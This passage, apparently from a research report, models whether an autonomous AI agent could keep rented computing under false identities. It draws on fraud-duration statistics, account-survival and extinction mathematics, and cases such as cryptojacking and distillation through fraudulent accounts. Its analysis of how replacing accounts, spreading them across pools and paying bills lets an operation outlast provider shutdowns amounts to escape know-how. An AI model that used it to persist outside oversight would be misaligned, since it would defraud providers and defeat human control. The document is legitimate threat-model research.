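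If d and e are now yearly chances of discovery and collapse, the same for every cartel, the chance that a cartel ends in a given year is

d + e − d × e

The last term avoids double counting when a cartel is discovered and collapses in the same year. The average duration is one divided by this total, both for discovered cartels and for all cartels. The 15% figure is an estimate of this total, so it equals the chance of discovery only if cartels never collapse on their own. The share of cartels that escape discovery could be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

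Harrington and Wei found the error in a calculation of the best level for European fines, in a brief to a US appeals court, and in one of Harrington's own earlier papers. *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation of Detection Probabilities* (Merino Troncoso, 2021) still describes about 15% as the probability of detection. The European estimate of 13% a year that Ormosi's results resembled also came from the durations of convicted cartels. The resemblance is weak support for Ormosi's detection rates, because the two figures measure the same thing only if cartels hardly ever collapse.

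Economists had also disagreed about the direction of the bias. Some thought discovered cartels were unusually short-lived because the authorities had cut them short, while others thought they were unusually long-lived because the authorities missed cartels that collapsed quickly. Harrington and Wei showed that discovered cartels are shorter-lived on average than cartels overall if cartels differ only in their chance of discovery, and longer-lived if they differ only in their chance of collapse. When both vary, the biases partly cancel. They calculated the bias for 81 combinations of assumptions, with average yearly chances of discovery and collapse between 5% and 15%. The average duration of discovered cartels ranged from 19% too short to 34% too long, and most errors were below 20%.

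Harrington and Wei then applied the model to 224 convicted American cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average. Nearly all came to light before 1993, when the government revised its leniency programme, which spares a cartel member that confesses. They began with a wide range of possible values for the average chances of discovery and collapse, how much each chance varied between cartels, and how closely the two were related. They gave more weight to the values that best explained the 224 durations, and calculated the bias that each set of values implied.

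The average duration of discovered cartels was between about 15% shorter and 10% longer than the average for all cartels, which was therefore between 5.3 and 6.8 years. The chance that a cartel would end in a given year was about 17%, with a likely range of 14% to 20%. Harrington told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that he had expected a larger bias.

These narrow bounds depend on Harrington and Wei's assumption that the chances of discovery followed a smooth curve with a single peak. This rules out a separate group of cartels with practically no chance of discovery. Such a group would not show up in the data, like the 300 unreachable fraudsters in the capture-recapture example. Harrington and Wei acknowledge that their results depend on the assumed shape, and describe them as an improvement on earlier estimates, but not as definitive. The assumption is harder to accept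 for fraud, because an impostor who pays every bill may have practically no chance of being discovered.

They tried to repeat the analysis for cartels formed between 1985 and 2004 but got almost no information about the bias. The data ended in 2004, so many of the long-lived cartels were missing. To test this explanation, they went back to the older data and removed the 43 cartels that had lasted more than 10 years, and most of the information disappeared. Removing 103 cartels of all durations made little difference. The longest cases evidently matter most, and a forecaster with only a few years of records on a new type of fraud won't have them.

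Telling whether schemes end through discovery or collapse requires outside evidence, such as data on cartels that had no need to hide. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) studies Finnish manufacturing from 1951 to 1990, when most cartels were legal and could join a public register. In its main model, a cartel had an 88% chance of surviving from one year to the next and an expected duration of about 8.5 years. In an alternative version, the annual survival chance was 94%.

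If illegal American cartels had collapsed as often as the legal Finnish ones, the 17% total would imply a yearly chance of discovery of about 6% with the first survival rate and 12% with the second, both below the familiar 15%. The comparison is crude because a cartel that can register its agreement openly is probably more stable than one that has to hide. If illegal cartels do collapse more often, the chance of discovery is even lower.

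### The fraud examiners' 12 months

The most widely quoted figure for how long fraud lasts comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that surveys investigators every two years about people who defraud their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases, in which the median fraud lasted 12 months before detection.

If the rates were constant, a median of 12 months would mean that d + e is about 0.058 a month and the average fraud lasts about 17 months. The table compares the durations in the survey with those constant rates would produce.

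| Duration | Share of cases | Share with constant rates | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | 29% | $40,000 |
| 7 to 12 months | 23% | 21% | $100,000 |
| 13 to 24 months | 22% | 25% | $150,000 to $168,000 |
| 25 to 60 months | 17% | 22% | $250,000 to $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | 3% | $1,115,000 |

The survey has more very short and very long frauds than constant rates of discovery and stopping would produce. A mix of frauds that tend to end quickly and frauds that tend to last would create this pattern. Rounding may explain some of it, because investigators seem to favour whole years. But if the frauds differ in this way, the 12-month median is probably biased, and the durations alone can't show in which direction. The direction depends on whether the frauds differ more in how easily employers discover them or in how soon the fraudsters stop.

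The way ACFE collects its cases probably makes the median too long. Each investigator described only the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and larger frauds tend to last longer. Of the investigators, 29% had handled more than 20 cases in two years, so the survey omits most of their work. The survey also excludes cases where the investigation was unfinished or the investigator wasn't reasonably sure who did it, such as when an employer found money missing but never worked out who took it.

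Durations also differ by how the fraud was discovered. The median was 6 months for frauds that employers found through surveillance or monitoring and 24 months for those they learned of from the police. ACFE suggests that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster. That may be true, but the 6-month median covers only the frauds that monitoring caught. A fraud that escapes an employer's monitoring for two years until the police call counts as a police case. The median therefore can't show how long monitoring usually takes to catch a fraud.

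The overall median duration fell from 18 months in the 2016 survey to 12 in 2022 and has stayed there. Faster detection is one possible reason, but fraudsters may also be stopping sooner, or the mix of cases may have changed. Better detection can even make recorded durations rise at first. *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels* (Zhou, 2011) showed that when detection improves, the least stable cartels break up immediately, so the cartels that authorities go on to discover are the longer-lasting ones. The average duration of discovered cartels therefore rises, then falls later as stronger enforcement shortens the lives of the remaining cartels. The durations of 126 European cartels were consistent with the initial rise after the European Commission revised its leniency programme in 2002. Only five of those cartels had formed since the change, so Zhou relied on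 American data for the later fall.

Even if workplace fraud were a good comparison and the rates were constant, 12 months would be the median time an AI agent could keep an account under a false name only if no fraudster ever stopped unnoticed. If half of all workplace frauds ended that way, an agent that never stopped would have a median of 24 months. If nine in ten did, the median would be 10 years.

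## Why one payout and continuing access are different kinds of success

Suppose a thief buys a phone with a stolen card and sells the phone before the cardholder reports the charge three weeks later. The bank refunds the cardholder, cancels the card and logs one case of fraud. If an AI agent had used the card to rent a server instead, the bank's entry would look much the same, but the agent would lose the server once the provider found it couldn't collect its money. So a fraud that succeeded for the thief would fail for an agent that needed the server for a year.

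The three weeks are invented, but banks do detect many frauds. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023) estimated from a US government survey that 23.9 million people had been victims in the previous year, not counting failed attempts. About 59% of the victims lost money, which roughly corresponds to success for the thief. But when the thief misused an existing account, 27% of victims found out because a financial institution contacted them about suspicious activity, and another 21% noticed the charges. Either kind of discovery could have ended an agent's access.

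### What each aim requires

| | One-time cash-out | Continuing access |
|---|---|---|
| What the fraud must obtain | Money, or goods that sell for money | Computing power |
| How long the account must work | Until the money is out of the bank's reach | As long as the agent needs to run |
| Effect of later detection | Usually none on the gain | Ends the access |
| Does stolen money need converting? | Yes | Not if the agent uses the computers itself |
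| Payments that must go through | One may be enough | Every bill |

Cloud contracts give providers many chances to end an account. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, normally bills monthly, but its customer agreement lets it bill more often if it reasonably suspects fraud. AWS may suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if the use could be fraudulent or the customer hasn't paid, and may close the account if the customer doesn't fix the problem within 30 days. Customers who leave voluntarily have 30 days to retrieve their data, but AWS doesn't promise this to customers it removes for cause. An agent could therefore lose its stored files along with its computer.

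Banks can often take back stolen money. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) lists five thefts from the bank accounts of American businesses and a charity. The thieves took about $5 million in total, and the banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it. Counting these cases as five successes would greatly overstate what the thieves kept.

To keep stolen money, a thief has to convert it into a form the bank can't recover, often through a "money mule", a person recruited to pass it on. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and sends on the rest. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and reverses the payment to the mule, who now owes $8,100. The thief still has $8,100, so detection no longer matters to the thief once the conversion is complete.

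Florêncio and Herley argue that the difficulty of turning stolen passwords into cash, rather than of stealing them, limits this kind of crime. They cite a report of stolen account details with a face value of $10 million being offered for $500, which would make little sense if the accounts were easy to empty. Their evidence covers only the United States and dates from 2011 or earlier, so the shortage of mules to move stolen money may have eased since then.

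An agent that wants computing power can steal it directly and skip the step of turning what it stole into usable money. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, reports in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* that one fraudster obtained more than $3.5 million of cloud computing but used it to mine less than $1 million of cryptocurrency, which he then had to launder. An agent that ran on those machines would have had the full $3.5 million worth of computing. But if it had to steal money to pay for a server, it would need to make that money usable, like any other thief.

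The agent also has the advantage that a provider can't take back three weeks of computing the way a bank can reverse a transfer. The agent keeps whatever it earned or copied elsewhere in those weeks, so losing the server is a serious failure only if it has nowhere else to run.

### The odds for one account

If a live account is equally likely to close at any moment, its chance of still being open after *t* months is

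chance of survival = e^(−μ*t*)

Here μ (mu) is the loss rate per month and e is a constant, about 2.718. At a loss rate of 0.2, the account has an 82% chance of surviving one month. Over a year, μ*t* is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, so the chance of surviving is e^(−2.4), or about 9%.

A thief who needs the account for a single day faces the same loss rate for a much shorter time.

| Loss rate per month (μ) | Survives a day | Survives a month | Survives a year |
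|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 99.98% | 99.4% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 95% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 82% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 98.3% | 61% | 0.2% |

The rate in the top row is close to the rate in the GAO's covert tests of the health insurance marketplace, and the others are invented. Raising the loss rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the thief's chance of success by less than two percentage points, but it almost eliminates the agent's chance of lasting a year. A provider could therefore get much better at finding false accounts after sign-up without much affecting the success rate of thieves who need only a day.

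A forecaster calculates the overall chance of success by multiplying the chance of opening the account by the chance that it stays open long enough. If 30% of applications succeed and the loss rate is 0.2 per month, a thief who needs the account for one day succeeds 29.8% of the time, and an agent that needs it for a year succeeds 2.7% of the time.

Florêncio and Herley make a similar calculation for a thief who hopes to take $10,000 in 1,000 small transfers. To have an even chance of escaping notice every time, the thief must keep the risk of detection below 0.07% per transfer. They conclude that the thief would do better to attempt large transfers. An agent with a monthly bill doesn't have that choice. To have an even chance of paying 12 bills without being detected, it must keep the risk of detection below about 5.6% per bill, or below about 1.1% for 60 bills.

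The 9% figure assumes that all accounts are equally likely to be lost. Suppose instead that half have a loss rate of 0.38 and half 0.02, so the average is still 0.2. About 1% of the first group and 79% of the second survive a year, or 40% overall. An average loss rate measured on new accounts can therefore make long survival look much rarer than it is.

### Replacing lost accounts

An operation with several accounts can survive the loss of any one of them. Let λ (lambda) be the replacement rate, the number of new working accounts gained per live account per month. If λ is 0.25, four live accounts gain one new account a month on average. With a loss rate of 0.2, the average number of accounts grows by about 5% a month. But an operation with only one or two accounts may lose them all before it grows.

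Let *x* be the chance that an operation starting with one account eventually has none, which mathematicians call extinction. The next event is either a loss, with probability μ ÷ (λ + μ), or a gain, with probability λ ÷ (λ + μ). After a loss, nothing is left. After a gain there are two accounts, and the operation ends only if both of them, and all their replacements, eventually close. If the accounts are independent, the chance of that is *x*². So

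*x* = μ ÷ (λ + μ) + [λ ÷ (λ + μ)] × *x*²

The equation has two solutions, *x* = 1 and *x* = μ ÷ λ, and the smaller one is the chance of extinction. If λ is at most μ, extinction is certain. Otherwise the probability is μ ÷ λ from one account and (μ ÷ λ)^*n* from *n* accounts, because all *n* lines have to end. Bansaye and Méléard (2015) derive the same result for populations in general in *Some stochastic models for structured populations*.

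With λ = 0.25 and μ = 0.2, the chance of eventual extinction is 80% starting with one account and about 11% starting with ten. Extinction can take a long time, so the table also gives the chance that at least one account is live after a year. The loss rate μ is 0.2 in every row.

| Replacement rate (λ) | One account: live after a year | One account: never dies out | Ten accounts: live after a year | Ten accounts: never die out |
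|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 20% | 99% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 50% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, apply the same comparison to AI agents that pay their own costs. They suggest that persistence becomes practical once an agent starts new copies faster than others take them down. But an agent with one account can meet this condition and still have an 80% chance of dying out, as it does at λ = 0.25. The condition is also stricter than a one-year forecast needs, because an agent with ten accounts has an 86% chance of lasting a year even if it replaces them at half the rate it loses them.

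Extinction is also permanent only if nobody restarts the agent. If a human helper opened one new account every two months and the agent replaced none itself, the agent would have 2.5 live accounts on average in the long run, and it would have no live accounts about 8% of the time. It would not be replicating autonomously, however, because it would depend on the helper.

### What replacements cost

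The model treats λ as a fixed number, but an agent has to pay for replacements. Suppose each live account earns $50 a month more than it costs to run, and each application for a new account costs $25 and succeeds 10% of the time. A new working account costs $250 on average. If the agent spends its whole surplus on applications, λ is 50 ÷ 250, or 0.2. That equals the loss rate but doesn't exceed it, so extinction is certain.

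If 15% of applications succeed instead, a new account costs $167, λ rises to 0.3, and an operation with ten accounts has a 98% chance of never dying out. A forecaster who took the success rate from fraud records could easily be wrong by more than the difference between 10% and 15%. That difference would change the odds of getting one account by half, but it could decide whether an operation that replaces its losses is certain to die out or unlikely to.

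An agent may not earn more than it costs to run. Qu and colleagues define an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs, including the cost of failed attempts. They cite one agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a different system that cost about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. These figures don't show that either system covered its own costs, and one good week is weak evidence of a steady income. They also cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance work in which leading agents completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. Models have improved greatly since then, so that result is a poor guide to what an agent could earn now.

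An agent that didn't pay its bills would have lower costs but a higher loss rate, since AWS and other providers can suspend customers for non-payment. Qu and colleagues point out that if an agent has only one account, the provider can stop it by shutting that account down, however much money the agent has.

### When the number of accounts changes the odds

An agent may also run out of identities. If it has 100 identities, each works only once, and 30% pass the check, it will get 30 accounts. At a loss rate of 0.2 per month, the accounts last five months on average, which gives 150 account-months. The operation ends when all the accounts are lost, however much money it has.

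Growth can also make every account easier to lose, for example because a provider notices similarities among them. Bansaye and Méléard show that extinction becomes certain if each additional member of a population raises the death rate of the others. Suppose λ is 0.25, a lone account has a loss rate of 0.2, and each additional account raises every account's loss rate by 0.005. Gains and losses then balance at 11 accounts. Their formula for the average time to extinction gives about two and a half years for an operation that starts with one account and nearly nine years for one that starts with ten, so an operation that is certain to end could still outlast the period most forecasts cover.

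Large numbers could also help the agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that work together to break into computers and add new agents to the group. In one example, a group of 16 succeeds in 10% of its attempts but needs to succeed in 20% to replace its losses, so it shrinks. Each doubling of the group slightly lowers its chance of failure, and the first doubling lowers it from 90% to about 88%. Above about 463 agents, the group gains members faster than it loses them, although no individual agent has become more capable.

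Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model and chose the numbers for illustration. They also assume that the loss rate stays the same as the group grows and that computing power and credentials don't become scarce. Renting is different from hacking, but agents that shared what they learned from rejected applications might also do better in larger groups. If so, a test with a few accounts could show an operation shrinking when a larger one would grow.

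### Accounts that close together

In the basic model, accounts close one at a time, but a provider that learns to recognise one false account may close many others the same day. The mass removals from the US health insurance marketplace were closures of this kind. Hermann and Pfaffelhuber (2018), in *Markov branching processes with disasters*, calculate what such events do to a population. If mass closures occur at a rate of *r* a month and each account survives one with probability *p*, extinction is certain when

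λ − μ ≤ *r* × ln(1 ÷ *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take λ = 0.25 and μ = 0.2 again, and suppose that once a year on average the provider closes half of the accounts. The left side is 0.05 and the right side is (1 ÷ 12) × 0.69, or about 0.058, so extinction is certain. In a typical year the operation grows by 82%, then loses half its accounts and ends up 9% smaller than it began.

If the provider closed accounts at the same average rate but one at a time, the total loss rate would be about 0.242, still below λ. An operation starting with ten accounts would then have a 29% chance of never running out of accounts. Closing accounts together reduces that chance to zero. Providers that shared information about false accounts might therefore harm such an operation even if they closed no more accounts overall.

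An operation can survive partial closures if it replaces accounts faster. At λ = 0.4, with the same yearly closures, an operation that starts with ten accounts has about a 95% chance of never running out, compared with 99.9% without the yearly closures. But if a single event can close every account, Hermann and Pfaffelhuber show that the operation is certain to run out eventually, whatever its replacement rate. An operation that keeps all its accounts with one provider may face this risk. Even so, if such an event happened once every five years on average, the operation would have an 82% chance of avoiding it in any given year.

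Someone who needs continuing access through a single account is much less likely to succeed than a thief who wants one payout. The same isn't necessarily true of an operation that can replace the accounts it loses, as long as its accounts don't all close at once.

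## Human frauds that depend on continuing access

Many criminals want a quick payout, and if none wanted anything else, fraud records would be a poor guide to how long an impostor can keep an account. But some thieves move fast only because they have to. According to the Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), people who impersonate a real person must act quickly because the victim will probably notice the charges. Other fraudsters need an account, a job or an identity to last for months, and at least four kinds of such fraud are on record.

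### Cloud computing that nobody paid for

Charles O. Parks III, a Nebraska man, mined almost $1 million of cryptocurrency on $3.5 million of stolen cloud computing. He ran the scheme against two well-known providers from about January to August 2021, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. He stole an average of roughly $440,000 of computing a month. Mining earns a little for every hour a machine runs, so Parks needed working accounts for as long as he wanted the income.

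While the scheme was still running, the providers asked Parks about his unusual usage and growing unpaid balances, and at least one suspended accounts. Prosecutors alleged that he set up five accounts at one provider and twice began using a new account within a day of a suspension for nonpayment and fraudulent activity, according to Reddick in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*. Parks later pleaded guilty to wire fraud, but these details come from the indictment.

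Calculating a loss rate from Parks's five accounts in eight months requires the dates each one opened and closed. If they ran one after another for the whole period and the provider closed them all, they lasted an average of 1.6 months, a loss rate of about 0.6 a month. At that rate, a single account would have less than a 1% chance of lasting eight months, but Parks kept access for about that long by replacing the accounts he lost. If the accounts overlapped, they lasted longer on average and the loss rate was lower.

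The criminal case came too late to limit his access. Police arrested him in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended, according to *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2024). In the meantime, he boasted in a YouTube video that he had spent ten days writing a "crypto script" and didn't work for the rest of the year. In August 2025, a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes.

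Prosecutors did not say in their announcements what led investigators to Parks or why he stopped in August 2021. He may have run out of ways to get new accounts, or decided that he had made enough. Only the first explanation would suggest that the providers' controls limited the fraud to about eight months.

### Remote jobs under false names

North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false, stolen or borrowed identities. It has deployed thousands of highly skilled workers around the world, according to court documents cited in the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. Each of these frauds brings in wages only while the worker keeps the job.

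Christina Chapman of Arizona used 68 stolen identities to help North Korean IT workers get jobs at 309 American businesses and two foreign ones. The scheme ran from October 2020 to October 2023, according to *US Resident Sentenced for Leading $17M North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (Apostol, 2025). It brought in more than $17 million for Chapman and North Korea, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

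The operation lasted three years, but most of the jobs were probably much shorter. Dividing $17 million among 311 businesses gives about $55,000 each. A worker on a hypothetical salary of $100,000 would earn that in about six and a half months, and one on $60,000 in 11 months. Because these figures are averages, many workers may have lasted only a few weeks while a few stayed for years. Each stolen identity was used at an average of between four and five businesses, so losing one job did not necessarily make an identity useless.

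The workers had real skills. An employer that gets working software for the salary it pays has less reason to investigate the person who wrote it, just as a cloud provider has less reason to investigate a customer who pays. A job could therefore continue without creating an obvious loss, unlike Parks's unpaid accounts.

The North Koreans also had help from Chapman, who was in the United States. According to Fortune (2025), she charged them $176,850, and the judge ordered her to pay that amount. It was about 1% of what the scheme brought in. But because they relied on one helper, hundreds of jobs could be discovered together. Prosecutors charged Chapman in May 2024 alongside another alleged helper, the Ukrainian Oleksandr Didenko (Paganini, 2025, *Arizona woman sentenced for aiding North Korea*). The published dates do not show whether an employer, a bank or an investigator first noticed the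 scheme.

Nobody knows how much of this fraud goes undetected. Fortune puts the total at up to $600 million a year. Chapman's scheme, one of the largest of its kind that the Justice Department had charged, brought in about $5.7 million a year, or 1% of that total. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the money came from operations that were smaller or had not reached a court. But the $600 million is an upper figure, and a total for undetected wages is much harder to check than the payments in a single criminal case.

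The success rate is also unknown. The 309 American businesses are the ones that hired the workers, and calculating the rate would require knowing how many others turned them down.

### Invented identities that pay their bills

Some criminals borrow money with synthetic identities and never make a payment. Others use the identities to open several accounts and pay on time for "months or, often, years", according to the Federal Reserve, so that lenders raise their credit limits. They then spend all the available credit and disappear, which the industry calls a "bust-out".

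The second group still wants one big payout, but has to keep an identity in good standing for a long time to get it. A criminal's aim is therefore a poor predictor of how long the access lasts. There is also no good average for how long these identities last. In its 2019 report, the Federal Reserve wrote that fraudsters maintain them for months and "sometimes" years.

The consulting firm Auriemma estimated that synthetic identities cost American lenders $6 billion in 2016, with an average unpaid balance of $15,000. Dividing the total by the average gives about 400,000 defaults. The estimate is rough and ten years old, and any count is uncertain because lenders often record these defaults as ordinary credit losses.

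The credit bureau TransUnion found that lenders had written off less than 30% of suspected synthetic accounts as uncollectable. The Federal Reserve inferred that the rest were behaving like normal customers for the time being. This is the best available figure on survival, but it isn't a survival rate because it doesn't cover a set period. If 30% of accounts defaulted within one year at a constant rate, the loss rate would be 3% a month. Over three years, it would be 1% a month.

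A snapshot of open accounts also overrepresents the ones that last. Suppose criminals steadily open false accounts at a lender, half of which last one month and half 24 months. At any given time, 96% of the open false accounts will be 24-month accounts. TransUnion's suspects may also include some genuine customers. The Federal Reserve warns that immigrants and people who have recently left prison can have short credit histories that look suspicious. TransUnion's data also omit false identities that nobody suspects.

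Lenders often don't discover that a customer was invented until after the default, so the account's recorded lifespan depends mainly on when the fraudster chose to stop paying. The account might have lasted much longer if the payments had continued.

Lenders' screening was weak when the Federal Reserve wrote its report. The report cites a study by the data firm ID Analytics in which models designed to catch ordinary identity theft missed 85% to 95% of likely synthetic applicants. Lenders and criminals have had seven years to adapt since then, so the figure may no longer apply.

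### Fraudulent accounts used to copy AI models

Distillation means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic and several US agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing it secretly with American ones. Distillation can take millions of answers, so the companies would need access for weeks or months.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers reached its Claude models through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The reseller's network also carried requests from unrelated customers, so not all the accounts were used for distillation.

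Anthropic made further accusations in a June letter seen by Reuters and in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In the table, an exchange is one request to Claude and Claude's response. The counts of accounts and exchanges may not cover exactly the same period.

| Accused company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Period | Anthropic's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
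| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | Not given | February post |
| Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | June letter |
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | September report |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | September report |
| Z.ai | 273 | Over 3 million | 10 days in June 2026 | September report |
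| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | September report |

Anthropic counted almost 25,000 accounts for Alibaba in June, but in September it gave a number only for the first pool. The second pool may have contained most of the others, or Anthropic may have changed how it counted. The exchange totals are easier to reconcile, because getting from 28.8 million in early June to 151 million by the end of July would have taken a little over 2 million a day, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reported.

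Adding up the accounts in the table would count some of them more than once. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies can use the same reseller.

Anthropic did not publish how long the accounts lasted, and it can't be worked out from the totals. If accounts open and close at a steady pace,

average lifetime = accounts open at one time ÷ accounts opened per day

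Z.ai used 273 accounts in 10 days. If 50 were open at any one time, each lasted just under two days on average. If all 273 were open throughout, each lasted at least 10 days. For comparison, Anthropic reports that a data thief used one company's stolen access key for about three weeks.

The Alibaba case shows that an operation can survive a mass closure of its accounts. Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. An operation with all its accounts in one pool would have had to start again.

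Many of the accounts may never have faced a strict identity check. Anthropic says it can require customers to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, and that it bans those who fail. The 24,000 accounts are therefore strong evidence that someone could open and replace many accounts, but much weaker evidence that impostors could pass a bank's checks.

### The dispute over who ran the accounts

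US agencies support the general accusation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They traced the activity to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Their summary mentions millions of exchanges but not the number of accounts. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, spoke of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to PC Gamer.

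Some of the agencies' dates can't be right. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. This is a reason not to rely on the agencies for exact durations, though it doesn't refute the accusation.

China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. In July, the ministry had already denied that Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model by copying American ones, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also objected at the time that there was no evidence of such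 copying.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the first accusations in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. In September, none of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai immediately responded to AP.

Anthropic competes with these companies and publicly supports limits on China's access to advanced chips, so it has an interest in the outcome. Outsiders also can't check the internal data it used to identify the companies. Its count of accounts is easier to trust than its attribution, because a provider knows which accounts it banned even if it is wrong about who controlled them. The count also matters more than the attribution for estimating how long false accounts can keep working.

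### Replacing accounts or keeping them alive

| Case | How access continued | Period on record | Help and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | New accounts after suspensions | About 8 months | His own companies; no known helper |
| Chapman's North Korean workers | Many jobs, with identities used at several businesses | 3 years | State backing, US helpers and real technical skills |
| Synthetic identities | On-time payments under the same identity | Months or years | Sometimes organised crime groups |
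| Alleged distillation by Alibaba | Thousands of accounts and a second pool | Over 3 months | A large company's money and staff, and commercial resellers |

Parks and the alleged distillers gave the providers reasons to close their accounts, so they had to replace lost accounts at a high rate to keep their access. The synthetic identities lasted because their owners paid on time. The North Korean workers did some of both, giving employers useful work and holding jobs at hundreds of companies. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but an impostor who gives the other side what it expects seems to need fewer replacements.

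All four also relied on people. Parks was a real person who could answer the providers' questions and had companies and bank accounts. Chapman lived in the country where her clients pretended to live. According to the ID Analytics study, only about half of synthetic applicants applied for credit digitally, so many of the others may have needed someone to visit a branch. The alleged distillers had staff who could deal with resellers. State backing was less common. North Korea's government deployed its workers, but the US agencies claim only that China's government probably knew about the distillation.

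### What the known cases leave out

These cases prove that some criminals want more than a quick payout. A well-documented fraud that lasted eight months shows that someone could keep access that long, but not how many others tried and lost their accounts in the first week.

Each case became public because something eventually went wrong. Parks left large unpaid bills, Chapman's operation attracted investigators, synthetic borrowers defaulted, and Anthropic recognised patterns in its traffic. A fraud without any of these problems could last longer and never become public. The periods in the table are therefore examples of how long a fraud can last, not averages or upper limits.

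As with other frauds, police and prosecutors are more likely to pursue large losses, so court records probably omit most small operations, whether they failed quickly or succeeded. People who were caught may also differ in skill from those who were not.

Suppose, using invented figures, that courts have seen five long-running frauds of a certain kind, and that one in 20 successful frauds of that kind ends in court. That implies about 100 successes. The success rate would be one in two if 200 people tried, but one in 1,000 if 100,000 people tried. A forecaster can't tell from the five court cases which rate is right without knowing how many people tried.

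## What fraud data can contribute to a forecast about AI agents

An AI agent that rents its computers has to get money and then find a provider that will accept it. Participants in the online discussion of *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) disagreed about which step would be easier to block. The essay argues that safety researchers have neglected the risk of AI systems copying themselves and running without human help.

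One participant thought that paying for computing power would be the easier step to block, and expected larger groups of agents to be easier to detect and shut down. Others replied that nobody tracks many of the world's powerful processors, and that many companies rent them out with hardly any identity check. One participant had rented three servers the week before, each with eight high-end processors, without any identity check. If some countries introduced strict controls, others might keep theirs looser to attract talent.

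That rental is evidence that some providers don't check. But the customer was a real person, who may have paid through a bank that had already made its own checks. The rental is also a single success, with no count of the providers that would have refused.

The two sides disagreed less than it first seemed. One participant doubted that anyone could shut down every rogue agent, but still thought governments could keep such agents away from most of the world's computing power. So the answer depends partly on how much computing power an agent needs. Another participant guessed that a leading model's weights might be five terabytes and require 8 to 12 of these servers at once. An agent built on one of the small open-weight models from the 2026 replication tests would need far less.

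The agent has to complete both steps. Fraud data cover the first step better than the second, because paying for a server under a false name may leave nobody with a loss to report.

### What criminals earn in total

Estimates of total criminal revenue may not show how easily an AI agent could fund itself through crime. In October 2024 Luca Righetti, who researches security risks from AI, compared several such estimates in reply to a forum question, *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*. The questioner worried that regulators might ban AI models expected to cause more than $10 billion of cybercrime a year. If cybercrime already cost $1 trillion a year, anything that made attackers 1% more productive would reach that limit.

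| Starting figure | Adjustment | Worldwide total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $5–10 billion in losses reported to the FBI | × 4 for the rest of the world, × 2 for unreported losses | $50–100 billion |
| $67 billion in US losses, from a 2005 FBI survey | The same | About $540 billion |
| 6% of people in the UK lose $200 each | ÷ 2.3%, the UK's share of the world economy | About $30 billion |
| $5–20 billion in illegal cryptocurrency payments | × 3, if a third of cybercrime uses cryptocurrency | $15–60 billion |

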